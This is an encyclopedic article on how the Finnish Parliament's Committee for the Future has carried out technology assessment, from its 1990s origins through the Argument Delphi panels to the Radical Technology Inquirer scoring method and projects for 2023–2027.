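# Technology assessment in the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future

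## Why Finland gave technology assessment to a committee of MPs

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions. Several European parliaments have an office or institute that does this work. The Parliament of Finland, the Eduskunta, instead gives it to the Committee for the Future, a standing committee of 17 MPs that has many other duties.

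The Committee for the Future grew out of a campaign to make Parliament discuss the long term, which more than four-fifths of MPs signed. Technology assessment was a separate cause with far fewer advocates, most of them scientists and engineers, and for twenty years no Finnish institution took charge of it. Parliament gave the task to the committee in 1996.

### An American idea in two European forms

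The term "technology assessment" dates from 1966, when a subcommittee of the US Congress recommended a body to carry it out. Rask, Eela and colleagues (1999), in *Teknologian arviointi, arvot ja osallistuminen* ("Technology assessment, values and participation"), quote the subcommittee's chairman, Emilio Daddario, who described it as a form of policy research that gives the decision-maker a balanced appraisal. It identifies the policy questions, works out the effects of different courses of action and presents the results, ideally before anyone puts the technology to use, so that unwanted side effects are known as well as the expected benefits.

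The US Congress had practical reasons for wanting technology assessment. DDT and thalidomide, once thought harmless, had turned out to be dangerous. During the dispute over a supersonic airliner, experts gave members contradictory advice, and members could not see the economic and political interests behind it. According to Rask and colleagues, many felt that they no longer controlled the administration or its specialists. In 1972 Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for members until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

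European parliaments began to adopt technology assessment in the 1980s, and two models emerged. In *The Emergence and Institutionalisation of Technology Assessment in Finland*, Miettinen, Eela and Rask (1999) call the older model traditional or instrumental. Experts collect and summarise scientific knowledge so that MPs can make better-informed decisions. France, Britain and Germany adopted this model, with units that work closely with their parliaments.

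Denmark and the Netherlands built their assessment bodies around public participation and tied them only loosely to parliament. The best-known Danish method is the consensus conference, which lasts three days. Experts present their views on the first day, a panel of lay people questions them on the second, and the panel writes a report on the third about what its members agree and disagree on. The report goes to parliament, interest groups and the press. Miettinen and colleagues suggest that the choice of model depends on who asks for assessment. In the countries with expert units, parliament itself usually asked for it. In Denmark and the Netherlands, the pressure came from academies, socially engaged scientists, unions, campaign groups and ministries.

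### A committee that handles almost no bills

Parties hold seats on the Committee for the Future according to their strength in parliament, as on other Finnish committees, so government and opposition MPs sit together. They meet in private. The committee's counterpart in the cabinet is the Prime Minister. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2013 survey by the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, attributes this pairing to the breadth of the committee's subjects and the Prime Minister's role as head of the national research and innovation council.

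The committee's main formal duty is to draft Parliament's reply to the Report on the Future, which the Government submits once in each four-year electoral term on a theme that the Prime Minister and cabinet choose. The committee hears experts, and the reply it drafts can contain resolutions asking the Government to act. These resolutions remain in force, even after an election, until the committee removes them. Since 2017 the committee has also received the Government's report on Agenda 2030, the United Nations programme for sustainable development, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page.

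The committee does little work on legislation. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, counted 82 statements that it gave to other committees between 2000 and 2018, only one of which concerned a bill. EPTA lists technology assessment last among the committee's five official tasks, though Salo and Kuusi (2001), in *Developments in parliamentary technology assessment in Finland*, included coordinating it among the committee's three key tasks, along with replying to the Government and monitoring futures studies.

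The campaign that produced the committee was largely the work of Eero Paloheimo, a Green MP and former academic at the University of Technology in Helsinki. Paloheimo entered Parliament in 1987 and told reporters that politics was too short-sighted. In *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?*, Arter (2000), who interviewed the people involved, describes five years of private lobbying in which Paloheimo canvassed almost every colleague in person. By 1992 he had collected a record 167 signatures for a private member's bill. Miettinen and colleagues count 168 MPs, apparently including Paloheimo himself.

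Accounts differ on what the signatories wanted. Miettinen and colleagues say the signatories demanded a permanent "Committee for Future Policy". Arter, who cites the bill, describes a constitutional amendment that would have obliged every new government to present its long-term plans to Parliament. In Arter's account, the committee came later, because someone had to respond to those plans.

Parliament's Constitutional Committee rejected the bill in September 1992. It argued that Parliament might receive several reports in one term if cabinets fell often, and that a coalition that had just finished its negotiations would be unable to write a good one. The committee also thought it would be odd to make a government report on plans reaching beyond its own term. It did agree that the sitting government should produce one report. Martti Tiuri, an MP of the conservative National Coalition, then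 proposed a compromise that left the constitution unchanged but required the Government to consider binding rules for a report in every electoral term. The plenary preferred it by 96 votes to 54.

The first report arrived in autumn 1993, while Finland was in its worst recession and negotiating its entry into the European Union. On 28 October Parliament referred it to a temporary committee, the first Committee for the Future, which finished its reply in December 1994. After the 1995 election nobody reappointed the committee for almost a year because, according to Arter, civil servants were reluctant.

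### Twenty years of technology assessment without an institution

Soon after the American office opened, Finland's Science Policy Council, the Government's advisory body on research, requested a study of technology assessment from Sitra, the public innovation fund that answers to Parliament. Pertti Kohi, a young economist, wrote the study, which Sitra published in 1976. Kohi had a background in cost–benefit analysis, and the report treated technology assessment as much the same thing with recommendations added. It proposed a working group and a trial unit, either in the Government Office or in the Ministry of Trade and Industry, with no role for Parliament.

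Nobody acted on the report. Kohi told Miettinen and colleagues in 1997 that the specialists had thought technology assessment added little to cost–benefit analysis, since Scandinavian economists were already counting social and environmental costs. Seppälä and Lemola (1995), in *Promoting Technology Assessment in Finland*, blame the report's failure to settle which part of the Government should take charge. The two explanations are compatible, since ministries had little reason to fight over a method that seemed to add little.

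Seppälä and Lemola, who both worked in Finnish technology policy, also describe a lasting imbalance between promoting technology and assessing it. Official documents gave the two equal attention. Promotion could build on existing research institutes and programmes, and it went ahead. Assessment had no such base and remained what they call the "weak line" of Finnish policy.

Futures studies did better in the same years. In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, 133 citizens petitioned for a futures unit under Parliament, and 136 MPs suggested something similar in a question to the Government. Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa was unenthusiastic, but the question led to an official committee and, in 1992, to the Finland Futures Research Centre. In its 1989 report, the committee discussed parliamentary technology assessment at length, but it recommended making VTT, the Technical Research Centre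 of Finland, the national centre for such work, with no role for Parliament.

Tutkas, the association of researchers and members of parliament, kept the parliamentary version of the idea alive. From its start in 1970, part of its purpose was to address the chemist's and engineer's complaint that legislators could not keep up with technology. Its founders modelled it on a similar Swedish association. According to Arter, about half of the 200 MPs belonged to it in 2000, but only between five and twenty took an active part in meetings. Its representatives attended the three European conferences on technology assessment held between 1988 and 1992, so they knew what other parliaments were doing.

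Tiuri, who wrote the 1992 compromise, chaired Tutkas and had been a professor of radio engineering. In a 1984 book, he had complained that busy MPs let their knowledge stagnate at the point where their careers began. In its first report, in 1994, the temporary committee recommended only that major laws and ventures go through some assessment procedure. Tiuri attached a dissent, arguing that ordinary committees could judge the social effects of ordinary bills, but that matters heavy with science were "too complex and alien" for them. He wanted a technology assessment office under Parliament that would act as a secretariat and be managed by the Committee for the Future.

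### The proposal of 1995

In 1995 Tiuri and twelve other MPs obtained money to prepare a plan. Miettinen and colleagues give the sum as 60,000 marks, about 10,000 euros; Seppälä and Lemola, writing before the plan existed, mention 100,000 marks in the 1996 budget. A working group started in September, with the support of the Speaker, Riitta Uosukainen, and commissioned a report from VTT's Group for Technology Studies. Reijo Miettinen wrote the report and delivered it on 21 December. He is also the first author of the 1999 history, which gives the fullest account of the proposal he drafted.

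The reasons for assessment mainly concerned Parliament's position towards the Government and did not include public debate. MPs were receiving more and more large government reports and were badly prepared to debate them. European Union directives, new to Finland that year, raised technical questions that Parliament wanted to take up earlier. The working group also argued, in a justification reproduced by Kuusi (2005) in *Technology Assessment*, that Parliament cannot supervise the Government unless it already has the knowledge to judge a bill or budget when one arrives.

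The group took its foreign model from Germany, where it went to see TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag. A research institute runs TAB under contract, and TAB's director described its work as "strictly oriented towards the information needs of the Bundestag". The group did not visit the Danish Board of Technology or the Dutch Rathenau Institute. Miettinen and colleagues write that it was "not interested" in bodies that leaned towards public debate.

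The resulting proposal had two parts:

- The Committee for the Future would be responsible for technology assessment and would rank the requests that other committees sent in.
- An outside research institution, which the committee would select, would prepare and carry out the studies under Parliament's control. It would also follow developments abroad and promote technology assessment in Finland.

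This already departed from Tiuri's office, since the permanent expertise would now be based outside Parliament. VTT's report named four candidates for the job: Sitra, the Finnish Academy of Technology, the Government Institute for Economic Research, and VTT's own Group for Technology Studies, which it recommended.

In April 1996, Sitra commented that the plan was workable if the chosen institution gathered the best experts for each project rather than doing all the research itself, and it offered to take on this coordinating role. According to the appendix to Kuusi's report, Parliament accepted Sitra's way of working but did not appoint Sitra or anyone else to the role. The committee's secretariat coordinated the projects instead, later with help from Osmo Kuusi, an expert on Sitra's payroll.

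Parliament declined a standing contract with an existing organisation, which would have been cheaper and less drastic than founding a new institute. The appendix says that the committee would select an institution, and the candidates were all existing bodies. Miettinen and colleagues likewise write of commissioning an outside research centre. Sitra's foreword to the same report says instead that the 1995 report proposed that "a separate institute should be established", but the discrepancy seems to come from the translation. In the Finnish original, Kuusi (2004), *Teknologian arviointitoiminta eduskunnassa*, the foreword refers to the *use* of a separate institution ("erillisen laitoksen käyttöä"), not to founding one.

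Parliament accepted the first part of the proposal. It revived the temporary committee in February 1996, and Arter calls technology assessment the "fundamental rationale" for doing so. In December the committee named a technology subcommittee, and Parliament gave it 350,000 marks (about 60,000 euros) a year. The subcommittee had one secretary. Parliament created no unit and hired no specialists. A different contractor carried out each study under a steering group of MPs.

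### Few backers, most of them engineers

Miettinen and colleagues explain the outcome by who took an interest in technology assessment. The future was a political cause in Finland, and there was a major fight over a committee to deal with it. Technology assessment entered Parliament as a minor function of that committee, and few MPs took an interest in developing it. Universities and research centres did practically no work on it. Unions and campaign groups, which had pushed for assessment in Denmark and the Netherlands, ignored it in Finland. Its main advocates in Tutkas came from engineering and were active in the Finnish Academy of Technology, which promotes the technological sciences and the success of Finnish industry. Miettinen and colleagues think this background also explains why Finland chose expert reports over public participation.

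The argument is persuasive on the choice of model but less direct on why the contract never materialised. Neither the 1999 history nor Kuusi's appendix records a reason. The most likely one is weak support, since so few MPs were involved that Parliament could leave the post empty with little consequence. The rivalry between VTT, which had recommended itself, and Sitra, which had offered itself, is also relevant, though nothing shows that it decided the matter. Technology assessment and the committee also depended on each other for a time, since the committee was revived in 1996 because of technology assessment.

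By the end of the 1990s, the committee could justify its existence without technology assessment. In December 1999 Parliament debated new rules of procedure, including whether to make the committee permanent (Eduskunta, *PTK 123/1999 vp*, 1999). The Constitutional Committee voted 13 to 4 against permanence, and several party leaders also opposed it. One MP recalled an experienced colleague's warning that this was "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". Supporters replied, among other things, that a permanent committee would have its members and meeting times settled along with those of the other committees (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan uusi työjärjestys*). They won a free vote on 13 December by 96 to 73, and the committee became permanent in 2000. Arter sums up their case in five main points, which range from better working conditions to the committee's reputation abroad and do not include technology assessment.

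## How the committee chooses, carries out and publishes assessments

The committee had no institute under contract, so it had to develop its own procedure, which it did one project at a time. By 2001 the procedure was fairly settled. A good example is a project the committee approved that autumn on information technology and social capital (the ties and trust between people).

Ideas for subjects came mainly from the committee's members, though the committee also asked other committees for suggestions. Osmo Kuusi, the expert on Sitra's payroll, talked to interested MPs and to scientists, judged whether a subject was workable and proposed people to carry out the assessment. The committee then chose the subjects and hired the experts, as Kuusi explains in an English appendix to the 2004 report. Next, a preliminary study, usually lasting two or three months, narrowed the subject. For the social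 capital project, the committee went to the University of Jyväskylä's Agora Centre, and Osmo Pekonen and Lea Pulkkinen wrote an unusually long preliminary study, published in 2002. The committee could still end a project after the preliminary study, as it did with one on renewable energy that it had approved at the same time as the social capital project.

When a project went ahead, a steering group of MPs from several committees supervised it, chaired by a member of the Committee for the Future. Kuusi took part as the permanent expert, and Ulrica Gabrielsson, a researcher in the committee's secretariat, was the secretary. Pulkkinen and Anu Mustonen wrote the final report on social capital, which came out in spring 2003. As the last step in a project, the committee stated its own conclusions, based on a draft by Kuusi. A full project took about 18 months on average.

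MPs therefore chose the subjects and authors and controlled the political conclusions, while researchers controlled most of the remaining text. Nobody was responsible for checking that text, and Kuusi found no established procedure for ensuring scientific quality or political neutrality. Kuusi called this a "time bomb" that could destroy the credibility of the whole activity. Parliament's allocation of about 60,000 euros a year was too small for projects done entirely by outsiders, and the University of Jyväskylä in practice subsidised the social capital study.

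### Three generations of projects

Kuusi counts ten projects between 1996 and 2003 and sorts them into three generations.

| Generation | Projects | Who supervised | What MPs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1995–1999 term) | Plant gene technology; computers in education; preliminary study on technology for older people | The committee's technology subcommittee and steering groups of MPs | Supervised the contractors |
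| Second (approved in late 1999, finished in 2001) | Knowledge management; technology for older people; energy | The whole committee, with steering groups drawn from several committees | Gathered material, weighted criteria or joined an expert panel, depending on the project |
| Third (approved in autumn 2001, mostly published in spring 2003) | Social capital; regional innovation; human genome and stem cells; renewable energy | As in the second generation | Worked in steering groups; in one project, held regional meetings and wrote part of the report |

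The first two full studies hardly seem to have followed the same procedure. VTT's Group for Technology Studies carried out the study of plant gene technology in food production. It had three authors: a systems analyst, a retired professor of plant biotechnology and a philosophy graduate. They interviewed Finnish scientists and interest groups, drew on reports from international organisations and foreign assessment bodies, and relied on existing polls for public opinion. The study was published in September 1998 and was about 200 pages long.

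Many MPs and researchers praised the report's coverage when Tutkas and then the full Parliament discussed it. Others complained that it made no recommendations, relied on experts and gave consumers a marginal place. The complaint about recommendations is a little unfair because, according to Miettinen and colleagues, subcommittee chair Martti Tiuri had asked for a source of background information for debate. They judged that the report served this purpose "quite well", but one of them, Mikko Rask, was also one of its three authors. The press took little notice, despite a press conference on the day of publication.

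Sitra ran and paid for the study of computers in education, which cost 2.3 million marks (about 387,000 euros), more than six times what Parliament set aside for assessment in a year. Nearly a hundred specialists reviewed research on the effects of computers on learning, surveyed administrators, teachers and students, and examined development projects as case studies. A management group of sixteen people from education and information technology worked alongside the MPs' steering group. The project produced eight reports totalling more than a thousand pages, and Miettinen and colleagues found the argument hard to follow among the "rambling data".

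Unlike the VTT team, Sitra's specialists made recommendations. They wanted more information technology in schools and a coherent strategy at national, municipal and school level, so that the country would get the full return on its investment. Sitra was renewing the national information society strategy at the time, and this study was one of the background papers. The study had a much more direct route to policy than the plant gene study, but Sitra was also responsible for promoting the technology it was assessing.

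In the second generation, MPs moved from supervising the work to doing some of it. They did the most in the project on knowledge management, which looked at how Parliament collects, shares and uses what its people know. Riitta Suurla of the Helsinki University of Technology's training centre managed the project, but most of the material came from visits by the steering group. The most important trip took the MPs to MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley, and to research institutions in Boston, Washington and Silicon Valley. The group also attended regional meetings in Finland and held discussions on the internet. This was the only project up to 2003 in which Kuusi found much direct dialogue between MPs and citizens.

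The third generation followed this example only in part. MPs were closely involved in the project on regional innovation, for which Pirjo Ståhle and Markku Sotarauta studied four areas of Finland. The MPs organised meetings with companies and local authorities and contributed texts to the final report. In the other projects, they mostly took part only through the steering groups.

Kuusi regards this involvement as the special strength of the Finnish practice, because MPs are more likely to use findings that they helped to produce. The drawback is that the people who choose the subject and collect the evidence also draw the conclusions. Jyrki Kasvi, the MP responsible for technology assessment, wrote in a foreword to Kuusi's report that MPs could not be objective, and that this was a strength because they could recognise the political questions in a technology. But he added that the reports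 had to show a range of opinion, and that there had been "clear indications" of MPs choosing pet subjects. Meanwhile, the committee had paid little attention to the effects of communication technology on working life, although about 22 per cent of the workforce already did some form of telework, mobile work or independent work from home.

### Kuusi and the committee's officials

Kuusi's post partly made up for the missing contractor. Sitra hired him for 2000 at Parliament's request, then extended the job through 2001 and again until the end of April 2003. He wrote an opinion on the methods and authors for every project from 1999 onwards, and was the main author of the final reports on technology for older people and on the human genome. He also drafted the committee's conclusions, so he could advise on a study, write it and prepare the political response to it. This gave the work continuity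 but left the assessor with little independence from the client.

The arrangement continued after Sitra's funding ended. From late 2003 Kuusi was responsible for a large project on the future of Finnish health care. In a later statement to the committee, Kuusi (2022) says he was its permanent expert from 1999 to 2011. He also says he came into conflict with the committee's leadership in the 2007–2011 term because he had encouraged members to deepen their thinking about the future by writing doctoral theses and had offered to supervise them.

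In February 2004 Kuusi proposed a modest alternative to this dependence on one person, a council of five experts with doctorates. The chair would work half-time, and four specialists, covering information technology, biotechnology, materials and energy, would each give a quarter of their working time. At least one member would help write each assessment, and the council would make sure that no report had serious scientific flaws. Kuusi had reason to worry about continuity. In the previous term the committee had set up a network of research units in different ministries, which usually met twice a year but had not met since the 2003 election.

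Later descriptions of the committee's staff include no such council. Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*, an interview from about 2022 with the committee's senior adviser, Maria Höyssä, puts the staff at four. Höyssä, a cultural historian, has held the post since 2017 and spends about a day a week at the Finland Futures Research Centre. While Kuusi wrote whole reports, Höyssä mostly finds and looks after the outside experts who write articles or speak at hearings.

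Of the other officials, Gabrielsson had been involved with the subject longest, having co-edited a book for Tutkas on Parliament and the future in 1987. As secretary to the steering groups, Gabrielsson brought experience from one project to the next. Paula Tiihonen, an earlier counsel to the committee (its senior official), gave a presentation in Speyer, Germany, in 1997 on the exchanges between Parliament and Government about the future. Olli Hietanen, the current counsel, keeps the minutes.

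### Telling an expert report from a committee position

The early reports appeared in a numbered series, *Teknologian arviointeja* ("Technology assessments"). Number 1, a preliminary study of plant gene technology, came out in 1997, and number 16, on the human genome, in 2003. Preliminary and partial reports had their own numbers, so the first sixteen numbers cover only ten projects. Kuusi's study of the Finnish practice was number 17, and a first report on health care was number 20. Each volume also had a number in the general series of Parliament's publications, so the same report can appear under two numbers.

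The committee now publishes technology assessments and other studies in a series under its own name, with numbering that restarts each year. Readers therefore cannot tell from the series title whether a publication is a technology assessment or whether the committee agrees with it. An article signed by a researcher gives that researcher's opinion, and a foreword gives the views of the MPs who sign it. The committee states its formal position in a *lausunto*, a statement usually addressed to another committee, or a *mietintö*, a report to the full Parliament.

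Some older volumes do not clearly separate the committee's work from that of individual authors. Part of the regional innovation report is by MPs, and Kuusi lists the English edition of the knowledge management study as a "Statement of the Committee for the Future", although it has three named authors. More recent volumes are clearer. The committee's *Cross-sectoral leading of knowledge and technology policies* (2023) opens with the committee's own foreword and conclusions, followed by a summary by Taneli Heikka and 17 expert statements by more than 30 authors.

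Höyssä told the Rathenau Instituut that all members sign the foreword to most reports, so that they feel committed to the contents. In the two 2025 publications described below, only steering group members signed.

### The studies for 2023 to 2027

The committee lists its current projects under one agenda item, "studies for 2023–2027", which was still open on 8 May 2026, according to the minutes of the committee (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta), *Pöytäkirja TuVP 21/2026 vp* (2026). The projects extend well beyond technology and include a book on changing world views.

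Steering groups now do more than supervise one study. Each has a broad theme, commissions publications on it and sometimes takes political positions. MPs volunteer for the groups. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 7/2026 vp* (2026) records that four members volunteered in late February 2026 for a group on a possible "generations act". The secretariat continued the preparations, and the committee planned to set up the group formally at its next meeting.

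The group on technology foresight commissioned three articles on quantum technology, which appeared in June 2025. *Kvanttiteknologian tulevaisuus ja kvanttiturvallinen internet* ("The future of quantum technology and the quantum-safe internet"; Johansson, Maniscalco and Lampila, 2025) deals mainly with encryption. Most internet traffic depends on public-key encryption, which ordinary computers cannot break in practice but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Mikael Johansson explains two defences, one using new mathematical methods that run on existing networks and the other using quantum states to distribute encryption keys. Sabrina Maniscalco describes what to expect from quantum computing within 5 years, within 15 and beyond. Suvi Lampila, who works for a data-security company, explains how organisations can replace vulnerable encryption.

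The six MPs who signed the foreword explain the technology, but they also compare the opportunity for Finnish telecommunications with the GSM mobile network of the 1990s and call for bold pilot projects. This preference for opportunities goes back to at least 2003, when Kuusi found that every Finnish project had emphasised innovation.

The second publication, *Sosiaalinen media ja digitaalinen arki* ("Social media and digital everyday life") (Ruckenstein, Uski and colleagues, 2025), came from the steering group on children, young people and families. Its four articles cover the influence of algorithms on young people's view of the world, support for families, the effect of parents' phone use on their children, and the rules in other countries. Minna Ruckenstein, a professor at the University of Helsinki, acknowledges that researchers know too little about whether and how technology companies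 manipulate young people, because the companies do not explain how their services work.

The MPs took a position before the expert report was published, the reverse of the order in Kuusi's time. In June 2025 the steering group recommended banning phones for the whole school day. The law that came into force in August is milder and forbids pupils to use phones during lessons, with some exceptions. The report came out later that year, and in its foreword the group again asks for stricter regulation.

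The committee presented both publications at public hearings in November 2025, something it had not done in 2003. All 17 members attended the first, on 26 November, where Johansson and Lampila spoke, according to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 46/2025 vp* (2025). The second, two days later, was closer to a launch than to a test of the findings, because all four speakers listed in Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 47/2025 vp* (2025) had helped write the publication under discussion.

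In October 2026 the committee released the digital-life report as an audiobook, made with the help of AI. Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026), a news story based largely on the committee's press release, describes it as the committee's AI pilot and an attempt to reach new audiences. Lotta Hamari, who chairs the steering group, said that Parliament's reports often receive little attention, a complaint Kasvi had made two decades earlier. The story gives no listening figures, so it is too early to say whether the format helps.

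### Tracing an effect on policy

It is hard to find a law or budget decision that changed because of one of these assessments. The quantum report came out two months after the Government's national quantum strategy, and the phone law did not go as far as the steering group wanted. The education study contributed to a national strategy, but Sitra led both.

Höyssä describes a less direct influence, in which members take what they learn to their other committees, sometimes in a later term. While the committee was preparing a collection of 15 short expert articles on AI, the European Commission published five proposals on AI and digitalisation, and parliament's European affairs committee asked the Committee for the Future for a statement. The European affairs committee asked again when the EU planned to strengthen its foresight work, and sent a translation of the statement to Brussels. These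 requests are evidence that other MPs value the committee's expertise, but they don't show that the statements changed any decision.

The strongest formal route is the resolutions Parliament adopts when it replies to the Government's Report on the Future. Parliament adopted sets of these resolutions on the committee's proposal in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the Government lists its response in its annual report, according to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 1/2023 vp* (2023). One resolution told the Government to base its next Report on the Future more on the ministries' own foresight studies. Höyssä credits it with producing a more integrated view than the Prime Minister's Office could manage alone. The resolution changed how the Government studies the future but did not change its policy on a particular technology.

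On 25 February 2026 the committee held a hearing on the threats and opportunities of AI while considering the first part of the Government's new report, which contains scenarios up to 2045. The hearing was not a separate technology assessment. Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026) lists three speakers, from the National Cyber Security Centre, the European centre for countering hybrid threats and the University of Helsinki. The National Emergency Supply Agency and the CRITICAL research project sent written statements. Only four members were present when the meeting opened, too few to take decisions, but others arrived later. At the same meeting the deputy chair, Timo Harakka, reported on a trip to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

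## The methods: expert panels and the tracking of emerging technologies

Finnish parliamentary committees normally hear experts in person or read their signed statements. Around 2000, Osmo Kuusi, whom Sitra employed to support the committee's assessments, introduced a method in which experts and politicians debated in writing without knowing who had made which argument. In 2012 the committee began developing a method for tracking a hundred emerging technologies at once.

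### Argument Delphi

In an ordinary Delphi survey, the organisers send the same experts several questionnaires and show them the group's answers between rounds, traditionally in the hope that opinions will converge. Kuusi's version, Argument Delphi, looks for alternative futures and the reasons behind them, so a disagreement that survives to the end is a useful result. Kuusi describes three rounds:

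1. The organisers interview each panellist for two to four hours, or collect written answers instead.
2. They turn the material into a set of theses, each with the arguments for and against it but no names. The panellists say whether they agree and, more importantly, comment on the arguments, usually by email.
3. The panellists meet to interpret the results. People argue differently face to face, so the meeting produces no new votes, and the final report relies mostly on the second round.

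A panel has 25 to 40 members. Kuusi compares choosing members to choosing a special committee, because each person has to add something the others lack.

### The panel on energy and health

The Energy 2010 project examined the health effects of energy production while Parliament faced a decision on a new nuclear power station. First, three specialists in radiation and three in fine particles from combustion gave short written answers to 19 theses. The main panel of 16 MPs and 20 other people then responded to the same theses with the specialists' anonymous answers in front of them. The organisers interviewed the MPs, while the others mostly answered by email.

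One thesis stated that the final disposal of nuclear fuel was an unsolved problem and that it caused the most significant health effects of nuclear power. After the second round, the panel had divided as follows:

| Group | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 0 | 5 |
| Energy companies and large industrial users | 1 | 6 |
| MPs | 3 | 12 |
| Groups that influence public opinion | 0 | 4 |
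| Total | 4 | 27 |

The three MPs who agreed worried about bedrock movement, groundwater, ice ages and the transport of waste across southern Finland. Some of the twelve who disagreed argued that radiation from the store would be insignificant and that fossil fuels would leave future generations a heavier burden.

The 27 to 4 result is less clear than it looks, because the thesis combines two claims. Someone could believe the disposal problem was unsolved and still think nuclear power had worse effects on health. In the organisers' summary, the opinion groups disputed only the claim about health. The researchers disagreed with the thesis but added that disposal was "a major ethical problem".

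Because the subject was so divisive, the organisers made no recommendations and left the conclusions to the committee. According to Kuusi, the committee took into account that so few panellists saw disposal as one of the hardest problems, and its final statement did not list disposal among the most significant problems of nuclear power. This was a questionable use of Argument Delphi, because the method is supposed to bring out arguments and the committee relied partly on a headcount. The MPs' steering group had selected the panel, and almost half of the votes in the table came from MPs, who were not experts on nuclear waste.

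### The dispute over anonymity

MPs criticised the use of MPs as interviewees, and towards the end of the project the committee discussed whether panellists should be anonymous at all. Kuusi gives the arguments on both sides.

The case for anonymity rests mostly on how people behave in meetings. A respected person can dominate, and others hesitate to contradict that person or to speak before they know what the majority thinks. People dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public or suggesting an idea that may turn out to be foolish. They may also have confidential information that would get them into trouble if they shared it openly.

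On the other hand, an anonymous expert can support in private what they oppose in public, or make groundless and self-serving claims without fear of being caught. Readers may also attribute an unpopular opinion to the wrong person. The most serious objection is that MPs often cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they have to judge it partly by the reliability of the person making it, which they can't do without a name.

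Kuusi accepted much of this and thought Parliament was justified in hearing experts openly. He still wanted anonymity for new ideas and for subjects that arouse strong emotions, on which experts easily split into camps. As a compromise, he suggested naming undisputed experts, such as the six specialists in the energy project, and sometimes hiding other people's names only while the panel was commenting.

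In November 2001 the committee decided that oral hearings must remain the main way of consulting experts. It also wanted to develop supporting methods, such as written hearings, and to clarify their advantages and disadvantages. This allowed for Argument Delphi, which Kuusi used again in the genome project and, from 2005, in a study of the future of Finnish health care.

### The genome panel

The project on the human genome and stem cells had no MPs on its panel. The subject required specialist knowledge, and Kuusi also wanted to avoid the criticism that the energy project had received.

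Four prominent people from genome research, stem cell research, ethics and business each nominated experts in their own field. Kuusi asked them to cover the range of opinion in Finland and to include one person who disagreed with them on as many issues as possible. The organisers interviewed 26 people for two to three hours each, and five more joined the panel later.

For the second round, the organisers sharpened the opposing arguments. They could do this because the arguments were anonymous, and panellists who objected criticised the organisers instead of each other. The 27 people who responded added about 50 pages of comments to a 60-page report. However, anyone who knew the field could probably have identified some of them, because the final report gave opinions by group, and one group contained only a young professor and two junior researchers who had worked at the US National Institutes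 of Health.

The second round focused on what Parliament could do, especially on whether Finland should set up a national gene information centre. The panel expected no important stem cell applications until after 2015, so the immediate question in that field was funding for basic research.

The committee asked for a wider public discussion, and Sitra paid for a book by Kuusi, *Geenitieto kuuluu kaikille* ("Gene information belongs to everybody"), which came out in 2004. Television, radio and newspapers covered the book, whereas only futures journals had discussed the energy project. Kuusi says the book's proposals led to preparatory work in the public administration. If so, this is one of the clearer effects of an early assessment, though it came through a separate book and the evidence is Kuusi's own account.

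### Alternative futures for elderly care

The project on technology for older people used Argument Delphi only on a small scale. It explored the future mainly with a table of eleven factors, including economic growth, immigration and how early the baby boomers would retire. Each factor had three possible developments, mostly over 15 years, and choosing one for each factor produced a scenario. The project wrote up five of the 177,147 possible combinations.

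In the scenario closest to the trends of 2001, the baby boomers retire early and exhausted and do not want to care for their relatives. Technology and foreign workers fill much of the gap. The committee concluded that extensive use of new technology was not always the best solution and that it would be better to help the baby boomers cope with working longer.

The committee's members also rated fifteen criteria for judging the technologies, from 0 (unnecessary) to 5 (of central importance). Positive contact among elderly people and between generations received the highest average, 4.5, while profitability for municipal finances received 3.2. The scenarios therefore concentrated on contact between generations and paid little attention to municipal finances. The ratings made the MPs' priorities visible, but they also left the study of little use to anyone who wanted to know about costs.

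### A hundred technologies and twenty areas of life

Each of these projects began with a subject MPs had already chosen. Ville Vähämäki, a Finns Party MP who chaired the committee's section on radical technologies, wanted a way to find and rank technologies in every field and update the list regularly. In 2012 the committee commissioned the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), a method of foresight, which is the systematic study of possible futures to guide present decisions.

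Kuusi did the preliminary study and then developed the method with the futurist Risto Linturi and with Toni Ahlqvist of VTT. Their first report came out in Finnish in 2013. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist 2015) describes the method for foreign readers.

The evidence comes largely from news about science and technology. For the first edition, the authors used a Facebook group of about 600 people, of whom about 100 suggested sources. By the second full edition, in 2018, the group had up to 2,600 members. The authors selected 1,600 links suggested by 213 people and sorted them into a hundred technologies, as Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022) explain in *Radical Technology Inquirer*. They often preferred popular science articles to the original papers because the articles were easier to read and obtain. They chose a hundred technologies mainly because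 the number is easy to communicate.

A "technology" here means a group of possible solutions to the same problem. The list includes easy 3D printing of parts, for example, because 3D printing exists but is not yet easy enough to be common.

The method also divides society into twenty "value-producing networks", areas of life such as passenger transport, health care, work and income, and power structures. Each has a dominant regime, meaning the present way of meeting a need, and a challenger regime, which new technologies could make possible within twenty years. In passenger transport, the dominant regime is private cars driven by people, along with public transport, and the challenger is driverless transport as a service. The "20 regimes" in the report's title is therefore a little misleading, since each of the twenty networks has two.

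### How a technology gets its score

In the 2018 edition, Linturi and Kuusi wrote a short statement about what each technology might do in each network, 2,000 in all, and gave each one points:

| Points | Expected effect on the network |
|---|---|
| 0 | No tangible evidence of an effect |
| 1 | Enough benefit to make the technology worth using |
| 3 | About €2–20, or 1–10 hours, per person a year |
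| 5 | About €20–200, or 10–100 hours, per person a year |
| 10 | One possible way to bring about the challenger regime, worth over €200 per person a year or affecting at least one person in ten every week |
| 20 | The same size of effect, but the challenger regime cannot do without the technology |

They also rated each technology's maturity from 1 (possible in theory) to 7 (competing products on sale and demand rising). The final score is the sum of the points from all twenty networks, multiplied by the maturity rating.

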